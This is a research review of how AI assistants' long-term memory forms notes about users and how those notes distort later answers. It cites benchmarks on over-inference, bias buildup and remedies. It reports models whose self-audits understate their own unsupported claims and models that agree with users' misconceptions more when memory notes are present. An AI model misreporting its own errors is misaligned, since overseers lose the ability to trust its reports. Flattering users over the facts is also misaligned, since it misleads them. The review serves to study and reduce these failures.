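| Assistant | How it forms memory | Health information from a chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Background process across many chats, plus saved notes | Can enter memory if the user shares it |
| Claude | Separate topics, saved during the chat | Not saved unless the user turns on sensitive topics |
| Gemini | "Insights" from past chats, plus saved instructions | Gemini may use sensitive information from chats |

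OpenAI's position on remembering sensitive information seems to have changed. In April 2025, Search Engine Journal reported that ChatGPT would not automatically remember details such as health information unless the user asked. OpenAI's current help page warns users that sensitive information can appear in memory. Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive, and the user can then allow it.

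A note that Claude saves in a new user's first conversation can affect the second. A process that reads many conversations can detect that a subject came up only once, but a new user doesn't have many conversations yet. OpenAI evaluates whether its memory carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. None of these tests directly measures how much of the memory goes beyond what the user revealed.

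Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives an example of this problem for a feature that also draws on a user's photos. Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. Like the father's click on the carp clip, these photos are accidental signals, and collecting more of them would only make the wrong conclusion look stronger.

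### How notes differ from a numerical profile

A recommender usually stores an estimate that moves a little with each signal, so if a user clicks a cooking clip by accident and ignores later ones, the effect of the click gradually fades. An assistant's note such as "loves cooking" has no estimate to adjust, so it stays the same after fifty conversations about other subjects unless the merging step rewrites it.

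The bandit analogy holds to the extent that the assistant's own choices determine the evidence it receives. Suppose a new user is in a hurry and asks for a short answer, and the system stores "prefers brief answers". From then on she gets brief answers and mostly finds them acceptable, but the system gets no evidence of how she would have reacted to a detailed one. Like the decoy profiles described earlier, the note correctly predicts her reaction to everything it leads the assistant to do.

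The analogy fails because users can state their preferences. A person who never sees an architecture clip can't click on one, but she can tell an assistant at any time that she loves architecture. A sentence like "I don't like golf" can also settle what hundreds of clicks could not. In a bandit, every observation is a noisy sample of one option's reward, whereas "I'm vegetarian" is close to conclusive and applies to thousands of future meals.

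Two other differences make notes harder to analyze. A click is a clear reward, but a user who accepts a mediocre answer without comment gives almost no feedback. The Beta estimate is also the same whatever order the clicks come in, while a language model that rewrites its notes after each conversation may produce different notes if the same conversations come in a different order. The formulas for the chance of getting stuck therefore don't apply to notes, and researchers have to measure what models write.

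### How much models invent from three facts

*Over-inference* means attributing to a user something that the evidence does not support. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MirageBench to measure it. The benchmark contains 150 fictional people, each with a hidden profile of 15 attributes, and the models receive three facts about each person. One person is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a cup of coffee.

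Fifty of the people fitted common stereotypes, fifty went against them, and fifty were neutral. Twelve models from seven families then did six tasks for each person, such as recommending a birthday gift or describing the person's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the answers into 143,616 claims about the user and sorted them into four classes:

- *Grounded* claims restate one of the three facts.
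- *Reasonable* claims go one common-sense step further.
- *Stereotype* claims rely on what people in the same group or job are supposedly like.
- *Fabricated* claims have no basis in the facts.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two classes. The judge could see the hidden profile but had instructions to classify claims only by the three facts, so a guess that happened to match the profile still counted as unsupported. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

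Rates across the models ranged from 35.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On average, about 26 percent of claims were grounded, 32 percent reasonable, 11 percent stereotypes and 31 percent fabricated. The task made a larger difference than the model.

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 57.8% |
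| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 27.0% |

A model can choose a gift for a user based on the fact that she climbs, but none of the three facts describes her home. Stereotypes made up 20 percent of the claims about homes, since the user's job was often the only clue. In the letters of recommendation, the problem was mostly that the models made things up, because a convincing letter needs achievements and they had none to report.

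Facts that went against a stereotype reduced over-inference. The rate was 37.0 percent for people who defied a stereotype, such as a kindergarten teacher who deadlifts 500 pounds, compared with 44.8 percent for stereotypical people and 43.9 percent for neutral ones. All 12 models had a lower rate for people who defied a stereotype than for those who fit one. An assistant may therefore invent more details about users who fit a stereotype, or don't visibly depart from one, than about those who give an early sign that they are unusual.

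These rates don't mean that about 40 percent of the notes in a real assistant's memory are unsupported. A user who asks what her home looks like is asking for a guess, which does no lasting harm if it stays in that one answer. It enters her profile only if the system later extracts notes from its own output. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the inferences incorrect. Extracting notes is more like answering this direct question than like writing a letter. But "incorrect" may be a weaker standard than "unsupported", so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

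### Whether a model can check itself

An obvious safeguard is to have the model check its own claims before the system stores them. Sun and colleagues asked each model to sort the claims in its answers into the same four classes, then compared its labels with the outside judge's.

| Model | Unsupported, by its own audit | Unsupported, by the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
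| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because the 95 percent interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06 and leaving out Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini weakens the correlation to −0.33. But the table is enough to rule out choosing a model by its own audit, because Qwen3-8B would look safest by that measure.

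Self-audits do better at comparing answers from the same model. When one answer had an above-median share of unsupported claims and the other a below-median share, Qwen3-8B's audit ranked them correctly 58 percent of the time and Qwen3.6-plus's did so 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Eight of the 12 models ranked such pairs correctly at least 75 percent of the time. A developer could therefore use a model's audit to decide which notes to check first, after using outside labels to set a cut-off for that model.

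### Inferences that pile up

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot on memory. It began with three facts about a user, and in each of eight rounds the model received a new message and updated a structured set of notes. The table shows the average number of inferred attributes in the notes for two fictional users, and the share of attributes that disappeared from one round to the next.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Removed per round |
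|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.5 | 125.0 | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.5 | 121.5 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 104.5 | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 19.0 | 102.5 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 13.0 | 82.0 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 50.5 | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 | 27.0 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.5 | 23.5 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 14.5 | 15.0 | 81.6% |

The models in the first five rows accumulated inferences fastest, with removal rates between 0.4 and 5 percent. If all notes were equally likely to be removed, about 97 percent of GPT-5.5's first-round inferences and about 70 percent of Qwen3.6-plus's would remain in round eight. GPT-4o-mini also removed very little, but it ended with only 27 inferences because it wrote so few. How much a model writes therefore matters at least as much as how much it deletes.

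A high removal rate isn't evidence of careful correction, because rewording an attribute can count as one removal and one addition. Sun and colleagues found no case in which any model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

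The pilot has serious limits. It used only two fictional users and instructed the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which favours growth. Every round also added new information, so some growth was appropriate, and the count includes both reasonable and unsupported inferences. The differences between models are more informative than the totals because all the models had the same instructions. Those instructions also do not easily explain the failure to remove contradicted notes, since they allowed the models to remove them.

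### Errors that feed on stored errors

A wrong note does more damage if later answers copy it and the system then stores those answers. Xiong and colleagues studied this in agents that store finished tasks instead of facts about people. They found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, even when that output was wrong.

One study tested an agent that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. With a fixed memory of 100 examples, the agent answered 16.9 percent of questions correctly. When it stored every task it completed, accuracy fell to 13.0 percent, although its memory grew to 2,411 entries. When it stored only the tasks it got right, accuracy rose to 38.9 percent with 1,012 entries.

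Using a language model to choose what to store gave mixed results. It raised the health-records agent's score to 31.4 percent, but a driving agent did worse with this filter (37.0 percent) than with a fixed memory (40.5 percent). Bad early entries can also do harm on their own. When the researchers added noise to the driving agent's initial memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new.

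The best filter in these experiments compared each output with a known correct answer. An assistant has no such answer for checking a note like "enjoys entertaining", so the closest substitute is to ask the user.

Stored remarks can also affect decisions on subjects they don't mention. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant, using six models and three memory systems. The user asked ordinary exam-style questions, but another model put up to 30 percent of them inside a prejudiced story, such as one blaming a setback on a social group. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the assistant score people who differed only in a trait such as race, age or religion. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

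When models used the memory system Mem0 and 30 percent of the questions were prejudiced, bias rose over 80 exchanges by 5.65 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only 0.72 in Claude Haiku 3. The small model Llama-3.2-3B was also resistant, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its lower sensitivity to context. Models that make better use of their memory may therefore be more affected by flawed content in it.

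When the stories concerned only one trait, bias on other traits rose in 70 percent of comparisons. Chance alone would produce a rise in about half, so the tendency is real but moderate. Stories about age often reduced other biases instead.

The simulated user made prejudiced remarks throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of steady input, and a single early remark might have no lasting effect. The experiment also concerns judgments about other people, not the assistant's picture of the user. Its most useful result for deciding what to store comes from a test in which Ma and colleagues had a separate model label suspected bias in the memory, so that the assistant could distinguish the user's opinion from fact. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the inspector, the rise of 5.65 points shrank to 2.55. With Llama-3.2-3B it grew to 6.25, so a small inspector can be worse than none. The paper variously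 describes the system as adding the labels before storage and after retrieval, so it doesn't settle when to apply them.

### Whether order matters more when a model chooses its evidence

Earlier in this report, a learner with full feedback recovered from a bad start, while one that chose its own evidence could get stuck. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) makes a similar comparison with ten language models, though for document search rather than building user profiles.

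The researchers wrote fictional worlds in which each question had a known answer. In one condition, the model used a search tool whose first page always listed the same three documents. One supported the correct answer, one supported a wrong answer and one was neutral. The researchers swapped the positions of the two documents that supported an answer and changed nothing else. The model could make three tool calls before it had to answer, and each call could either run a search or open one document.

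Putting the misleading document first made the models 7.6 to 66 percentage points more likely to give the wrong answer. The effect was statistically detectable in nine of the ten models, and missing responses left the result for the tenth, Claude Fable 5, uncertain. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points.

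When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the correct document, and in 43 percent of the trials in which it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of trials even after opening the correct document. More exploration would therefore help Claude Opus 5 but not MiniMax M2.5.

A wrong suggestion from the user also affected the models differently. It reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, and the search results contained evidence against the suggestion much less often. GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21.2 points, although its search results contained such evidence as often as they did without the suggestion. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no accuracy.

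These results fit the theory, but the two conditions differed in more than who chose the evidence. The searching models saw short extracts, had a limited number of calls for opening documents and often ended up with less information. Xiao and Yu say the comparison is not matched for difficulty. A cleaner test would give a second model the same documents the first had opened, in the same order. If both made the same errors, the cause would be missing evidence, but if only the first did, having chosen the evidence would be part of the problem.

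An assistant talking to a new user is closer to the searching models, since its questions and suggestions affect what she tells it next. If a note says that she has diabetes, the assistant may ask about her blood sugar and never ask who the question was for. Nobody has yet tested whether order effects of this size occur in assistant memory.

### One question about diabetes

Suppose a woman's first question to an assistant is which breakfasts suit someone with type 2 diabetes. Her father has just been diagnosed, but she doesn't mention him. When she asks for a birthday cake recipe a month later, the assistant's answer depends on what it stored from her first question.

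| Stored | Is it true? | What the assistant can do about the cake |
|---|---|---|
| "Has diabetes" | Not for her | Give a low-sugar recipe without asking |
| "Asked about diabetes" | Yes | Ask whether the cake should be low in sugar |
| Nothing | Nothing to be wrong | Give an ordinary recipe |

Suppose 40 percent of people who ask this question have diabetes themselves. Suppose also that each time the subject matters later, acting on a correct note is worth 1 unit to the user, acting on a wrong one is worth −2, and asking her is worth −0.2. For a single later occasion, storing "has diabetes" is worth $0.4 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 2 = -0.8$. Storing "asked about diabetes" and then asking is worth $0.4 \times 1 - 0.2 = 0.2$, and storing nothing is worth 0.

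More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the inference is right, $b$ the benefit of a correct note, $h$ the harm of a wrong one, $c$ the cost of asking once and $n$ the number of later occasions on which the note would be used. Storing the inference as a fact is better than asking if

$$p > 1-\frac{c}{nh},$$

and keeping a tentative note and asking is better than storing nothing if

$$p > \frac{c}{nb}.$$

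These thresholds are 90 and 20 percent if the subject comes up once more, and 99 and 2 percent if it comes up ten more times. The longer a note will go uncorrected, the more certain the system should be before storing it as a fact, and the more worthwhile it is to ask a single question first. If the system could not ask, the threshold for storing the fact would be only 67 percent, however often the subject came up.

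The calculation doesn't include privacy. "Asked about diabetes" is accurate, but it puts a health topic into a profile that the user may not know exists. For such topics, a sensible default, which Claude follows, is to store nothing until the user agrees. People who have diabetes must then mention it again, and may get unsuitable advice if they forget. But storing nothing can't lock in a mistake, because the assistant can learn as much from the next conversation as it could from the first.

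A system can also come to treat a tentative note as fact. Suppose it stores "probably has diabetes" and starts offering low-sugar recipes, which the woman politely accepts. If the merging step treats each of these chats as three times as likely for a user with diabetes as for one without it, the estimate rises from 40 to 67 percent after one chat, 86 after two and 95 after three, passing the 90 percent threshold although she has revealed nothing new. The recipes were low in sugar because of the note, so they should not have counted as evidence for it. A recommender makes the same error when it treats clicks on clips it chose as independent evidence of what a user likes.

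### Rules for writing a note

The example suggests recording what happened before recording what it might mean. The record "Asked which breakfasts suit type 2 diabetes" stays true whatever the system learns later, and the system can replace its explanation of the question with a better one without losing that record. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. For a new user, it helps to divide the stated items further.

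| Label | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Stated about the user | "I'm vegetarian" | Use as a fact until she says otherwise |
| Stated about someone else | "My father has diabetes" | Use only for questions that concern him |
| Observed | Asked about breakfasts for diabetes | Use as a reason to ask |
| Inferred, with evidence | May cook for someone with diabetes | Treat as a guess and drop it if it doesn't hold up |
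| Generated without evidence | Lives in a modern apartment | Do not store |

The last row follows from MirageBench. An assistant may have to invent details for a letter or a story, so the extraction step should take facts about the user only from what the user wrote. It should also ignore any later behaviour that the note caused, as with the low-sugar recipes.

An assistant should wait for evidence from more than one conversation before inferring a lasting trait. Three questions about diabetes in one evening probably have the same cause, as the father's five fishing clips did. Even evidence from many conversations can mislead if one cause persists. The golfer's photos come from many days, and the assistant could learn the reason for them only by asking him or from a remark about his son.

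Labels are useful only if the system keeps them when it merges notes. Bensal and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that compressing conversations into memory preserved misconceptions while discarding the context that would have cleared them up. A system that shortens "asked about diabetes, unclear for whom" to "diabetes" loses the uncertainty recorded during extraction. The merging step should copy the label and the link to the evidence unchanged, and it should upgrade an inference to a stated fact only when the user confirms it. The link should include the user's words, because some services can keep a note after the chat it came from is gone.

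The thresholds also require the model's stated probabilities to match how often its inferences are right. A developer can check this by collecting inferences that the model rates at 90 percent and asking users which ones are right. If only 60 percent are, the developer should treat the model's 90 percent as 60 percent. The self-audit results suggest checking each model separately and repeating the check after every model update.

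A matched-copy test can then show whether the rules work. Two copies of the same simulated user would have the same eight conversations, but one would ask about diabetes in the first conversation and the other in the last. If their final notes differ more than those of baseline pairs that had identical conversations in the same order, the order is still affecting the profile. Checking the labels as well as the text would show whether "asked about diabetes" turned into "has diabetes" more often when it came first and went through seven more rounds of merging.

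## Deciding when an assistant uses what it has stored

A stored note affects a user only when it influences an answer. The hurried user in the previous section once asked for a short reply, and her assistant stored "prefers brief answers". The harm from that note depends on how often the assistant adds it to a prompt and how the model uses it there.

### How one note reaches many answers

Some systems insert the user's whole profile into every prompt. Others retrieve only the notes whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The voice assistant in *Jarvis* (2026) does both. It loads the profile into every decision and fetches older facts on demand, keeping at most three of twelve candidates.

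Retrieving only the most similar notes gives a new user little protection. If a system always retrieves nine notes, a user with nine or fewer has all of them included in every prompt. Once she has a hundred, each has about a 9 percent chance of being included with a question unrelated to any of them. The first notes therefore appear in the largest share of prompts when the least evidence supports them.

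A stored note can be on the same subject as a request and still lead to a poor answer. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help her sleep. The system retrieves the note about her taste because the request also concerns music, and the assistant may then recommend fast tracks.

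The answer can then enter memory, because some systems extract facts from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. *AMemGym* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, includes a memory-update prompt that instructs the model to do this. The answer can also change what the user says next. Someone who gets three-sentence replies about mortgages may start asking short, factual questions, which look like further evidence that she likes brevity.

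### Personal details in the wrong place

Feng, Gan and colleagues built RPEval, a benchmark whose test set has 953 human-checked pairs, each containing a stored preference and a request. For each pair, a model had to choose whether to ignore the preference, combine it with general suggestions or let it dominate the answer. The table shows how often humans and models were right.

| | When ignoring the preference was right | When letting it dominate was right |
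|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 24% |

The models were bad at ignoring irrelevant preferences, even though their instructions told them to judge whether each preference applied. When the prompt contained three to eight irrelevant preferences, humans dismissed all of them in 75 percent of cases, while the models did so in 0 to 12 percent. Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. That fits the three larger models in the table, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest, had the lowest score.

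Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested models' written answers to 1,700 questions prepared for 20 users with long conversation histories. They ran each model without memory and with four memory systems. Memory lowered the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. Some questions were unrelated to the user's history, such as one about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS from a user who often talked about cooking. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for leaving out needless personal details when it had no memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system.

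A model without memory has no record of the user's cooking to bring up, so its near-perfect score was guaranteed. About half of the benchmark instead measures how similar a model's answers to related questions are to each other, and some of that similarity could be desirable consistency. The more useful finding, about the mechanism, is that the memory systems returned notes even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the internal weight a model gives to each part of its input, and it is only indirect evidence of what caused an answer.

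Newer models have the same problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. The models answered both suitably in 3.6 to 18.3 percent of the scored pairs, and they used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent.

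In one pair of situations, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee. In the first, she asks what to order at a market. In the second, she has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the ordinary coffee for the second situation when choosing from four ready-made replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told her to skip the urn and have coffee at another shop later. This was typical. Even in pairs where a model had chosen both replies correctly, its own answers used the preference both times in at least 71.8 percent of cases. Every situation in the benchmark was designed to test whether a model can tell when a preference applies, so these rates don't show how often the problem comes up in everyday use.

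### What a brief answer leaves out

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested a note almost identical to the one in the running example. The benchmark has 100 everyday questions, each with two or three facts that the user needs to decide safely or well. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn her about carbon monoxide.

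With neutral memory, between 4 and 16 percent of answers from the five models left out at least one critical fact. Adding the line "prefers short, simple answers" raised this from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 9 to 27 for GLM-5.3 Flash and from 4 to 12 for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78 and 96 percent of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. On twenty questions that depended on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, the models almost never chose for the user when memory was neutral, but did so in 3 to 38 percent of answers when it included the line about short answers.

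A passing remark can have a similar effect. In another condition, the user mentioned while organizing a garage or planning a menu that she gets anxious and is hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78 to 100 percent of their notes, and their later answers on other subjects left out critical facts 3 to 14 percentage points more often than answers given with neutral memory. Part of that increase came from having any earlier chat, and compared with the same chat without the remark, the effect was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 8 points.

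The answers lost facts mostly because they were shorter. Across all models, notes about the user made answers 14 points more likely to omit a fact, but only 3 points more likely when comparing answers of the same length. Cahyono found no clear evidence that the brevity note led to worse decisions, but the reader in that test was another language model, which could fill gaps from its own knowledge in a way human readers may not be able to.

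This harm is especially likely to last because the user may not notice it. Someone who hears fast music at bedtime can recognize the mistake and complain, but someone whose short answer omits a carbon monoxide warning has no reason to ask for longer answers.

### Emotional reasoning

A user's profile can also change a model's judgments about other people. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin most likely feels when he learns of an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer is joy. The researchers also gave the models user profiles, each in an advantaged and a disadvantaged version. The user's background should make no difference to the answers.

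Accuracy changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9 percent without a profile to 80.1 percent with an advantaged profile and 77.4 percent with a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 84.9 percent to 64.9 and 62.2 percent, respectively. GPT-OSS 20B improved by about 6 points with either profile.

In the models with the largest drops, having any profile mattered much more than which version it was. The difference between the two versions favoured advantaged users by at most about 5 points, and in Qwen2.5 7B it favoured disadvantaged users by 7. The test also had only 33 questions after the researchers removed those whose answers might reasonably depend on the person, so each question is worth 3 points. The large drops are convincing evidence that irrelevant notes can interfere with reasoning, but the evidence for a consistent bias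 against disadvantaged users is weaker.

### Undue agreement

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) compared memory notes, which can lose the context of a remark, with the full conversations they came from. A simulated user expressed a misconception over several turns, and a model later answered a question on the same subject. The paper's main measure was *sycophancy*, which it defined as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without context but got wrong, in line with the user's misconception, when given the conversation or the notes.

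On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the wrong answer in 5.7 percent of cases when it had the full conversation. When it had notes from a commercial memory system instead, the rate was 18.1 percent with Zep, 34.3 percent with MemOS and 41.2 percent with Mem0. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1 percent with the full conversation to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent with notes. Accurate notes were just as influential. With them, GPT-5.2 corrected 72 to 87 percent of the moral questions it had answered wrongly without them.

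The researchers also varied how the first conversation went. The table gives the later rate of sycophancy on moral questions.

| First conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supports the misconception | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant objects, user holds firm | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant objects, user accepts the correction | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

What the assistant says in one conversation can therefore affect its answers in the next, especially if it leads the user to withdraw a claim. An assistant whose notes make it more agreeable will object less often, so the user will have fewer occasions to withdraw a mistaken claim. Bensal and colleagues measured only one pass through this loop.

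Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, defined the problem more strictly, because agreeing with a user who is right does no harm. They wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim they had already labelled for validity, and counted agreement only when the claim called for correction or qualification. Their automated grader matched the majority of human judges on 92 percent of a validation set.

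Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect depended on whether the profile matched the message.

### Why a profile's effect shrinks during a conversation

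Bhattacharjee and colleagues also placed a conversation of 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) between the profile and the final message. One version consisted of unrelated maths, science and coding questions, and another of conversations that matched the person in the profile. The table shows the percentage-point change in inappropriate agreement relative to a message with no profile or conversation.

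| Before the final message | Without the profile | With the profile | Added by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0 | +6.97 | 6.97 |
| Analytical conversation | −1.45 | +2.42 | 3.87 |
| Conversation matching the profile | about +1.7 | +3.53 | 1.82 |

The researchers call the first row a cold start, meaning an empty conversation rather than a new user. They suggest two explanations for the smaller effects in the other rows. *Dilution* means the profile loses influence because a lot of other text now separates it from the message. *Redundancy* means the conversation already contains the same information, so the profile adds little.

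The analytical conversation contains nothing about the user, so redundancy cannot explain the fall from 6.97 to 3.87. If the matching conversation dilutes the profile by the same amount, dilution accounts for 3.10 points of the total fall and redundancy for the remaining 2.05, which brings the score to 1.82. This split is approximate because a long series of maths questions may also make a model more critical. The series lowered agreement by 1.45 points even without a profile.

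If deleting a stored note would change little late in a conversation, that is evidence against lock-in only if the conversation has diluted the note's influence. Suppose a note wrongly records that a user wants encouragement about her business plan. If she works through her accounts with the assistant and it then judges the plan more on its merits, the note's influence has been partly diluted. But suppose the note leads to encouraging replies, and she responds by talking about the plan with growing confidence. Deleting the note would then change little because the conversation itself now makes the assistant as likely to agree with her as the note did.

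The Pólya urn behaves in the same way. After 100 clicks, 80 of them on A, the share of A is 79.4 percent. Removing the first click lowers it by only 0.2 points, although that click helped cause many of the later ones. A small effect from deleting an early signal can mean that the system has recovered from it, or that the signal has already influenced the later ones.

The totals support this reading. A profile followed by a matching conversation raises agreement by 3.53 points, compared with 2.42 points when the conversation is analytical, even though the profile itself adds less in the matching case. If the system puts the profile at the top of the prompt, dilution also starts over in each new conversation, so someone who asks only one question per conversation gets the full effect every time.

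The conversations in this study were fixed in advance, so the profile could not influence them. To test whether a profile makes itself redundant by shaping the conversation, researchers could have the same simulated user talk to an assistant with a profile and to one without. Before a final question, they would delete the profile from half of the conversations that had one. If the answers still differed between conversations that lost their profile and those that never had one, the profile's effect would have survived in the conversation.

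### Single answers and longer histories

RPEval, *OP-Bench*, *PairPref*, the emotional reasoning test and the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare individual answers with and without memory, or with different notes. The study by Bensal and colleagues and Cahyono's test of a passing remark trace a conversation into notes and then into a later answer. None of these experiments follows one profile through repeated use.

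The eight-round pilot by Sun and colleagues followed the same notes over time, but it counted them and did not test how they affected answers. The simulation by Ma and colleagues described in the previous section tracked both memory and decisions over 100 exchanges, though its simulated user kept making prejudiced remarks. There is therefore good evidence that a note can distort the next answer, but much less evidence on whether the distortion grows, fades or stays the same over months.

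### What a remedy might lose

An assistant could avoid every irrelevant personal remark by ignoring its notes, so a remedy has to be judged by the useful personalization it loses as well. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, show that there isn't much to spare. They gave 16 systems conversations containing 1,000 preferences and tested each preference in two ways. The *Know* test asked about it directly, for example whether the user had any seasonal allergies. The *Act* test set a task where it mattered but did not mention it, such as planning a spring picnic. The *utilization rate* is

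$$\frac{\text{preferences that pass both tests}}{\text{preferences that pass the Know test}}.$$

Even the best systems acted on at most about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. GPT-4o-mini reached 16.3 percent with the full conversation history and 54.6 percent with Mem0. Systems were least likely to act on preferences about health and therapy, although they recalled these about as well as others. One assistant stored a user's peanut allergy and later recommended pad thai with crushed peanuts.

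Models both overuse and underuse their notes, probably because a love of rhythm and a request for music are obviously about the same thing, whereas connecting pollen to a picnic takes an extra step of reasoning. If so, telling a model to use memory less would reduce overuse but worsen underuse.

### Comparing the remedies

*Reasoning about relevance.* Feng, Gan and colleagues propose a method called RP-Reasoner, which starts from what the user might have meant. If $q$ is the request, $m$ the notes and $i$ a possible intention, it relies on

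$$P(i\mid q,m)\;\propto\;P(q\mid i,m)\,P(i\mid m).$$

The model lists possible intentions, some that use the notes and some that don't. For each one, it predicts how the user would have phrased the request and compares this with what she wrote. Someone who wanted rhythmic music to fall asleep to would probably have mentioned the rhythm, so a plain request for sleep audio counts against that reading. The model also ranks the intentions by how plausible they are for this user and picks the one with the best combined rank. Simply reminding models to check relevance had no such benefit. According to the paper, RP-Reasoner also resolved about 80 percent of a set of failures from a commercial assistant.

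Cahyono's remedy postpones the question of relevance. The model first lists the facts this user must know, without seeing her stored preferences, and only then writes a short answer that has to include those facts. Cahyono tested this with a memory describing an anxious user who preferred brevity and who also asked the assistant to keep it simple. In four of five models, the two-step method reduced missing facts more than a one-line instruction did. The instruction mostly added a statement to the answers that something had been left out.

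*Grouping notes by domain.* In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept every note in the prompt but sorted them under headings such as health, finance and family. This reduced *leakage*, in which notes from one part of life affect answers about another, and the models used helpful notes slightly more often. The rate of undue agreement barely changed, falling from 96.5 percent to about 95 percent on their benchmark, probably because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is filed under the heading relevant to questions about it. The tests involved only about 16 notes at a time, and notes that fit several headings still caused errors.

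*Learning from people's preferences.* For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with notes about the person and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7 percent of the time and the one without it 41.9 percent. When the instructions encouraged heavy use of memory, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent. The researchers selected questions where memory made a large difference, so these shares don't describe typical use.

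They then trained a simple model to predict which answer people would prefer, using 12 features such as the relevance of the notes and the length of the answer. It was right in 72.8 percent of clear cases, which is close to how consistent people were. When they judged the same pairs again three days later, 73.9 percent of their strong preferences still favoured the same answer. An ordinary language-model judge was right in 58.1 percent of clear cases. A version of the judge that combined both orders of presentation favoured the answer with memory 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 45.0 percent for people. Training an assistant with such a judge would probably make it overuse memory.

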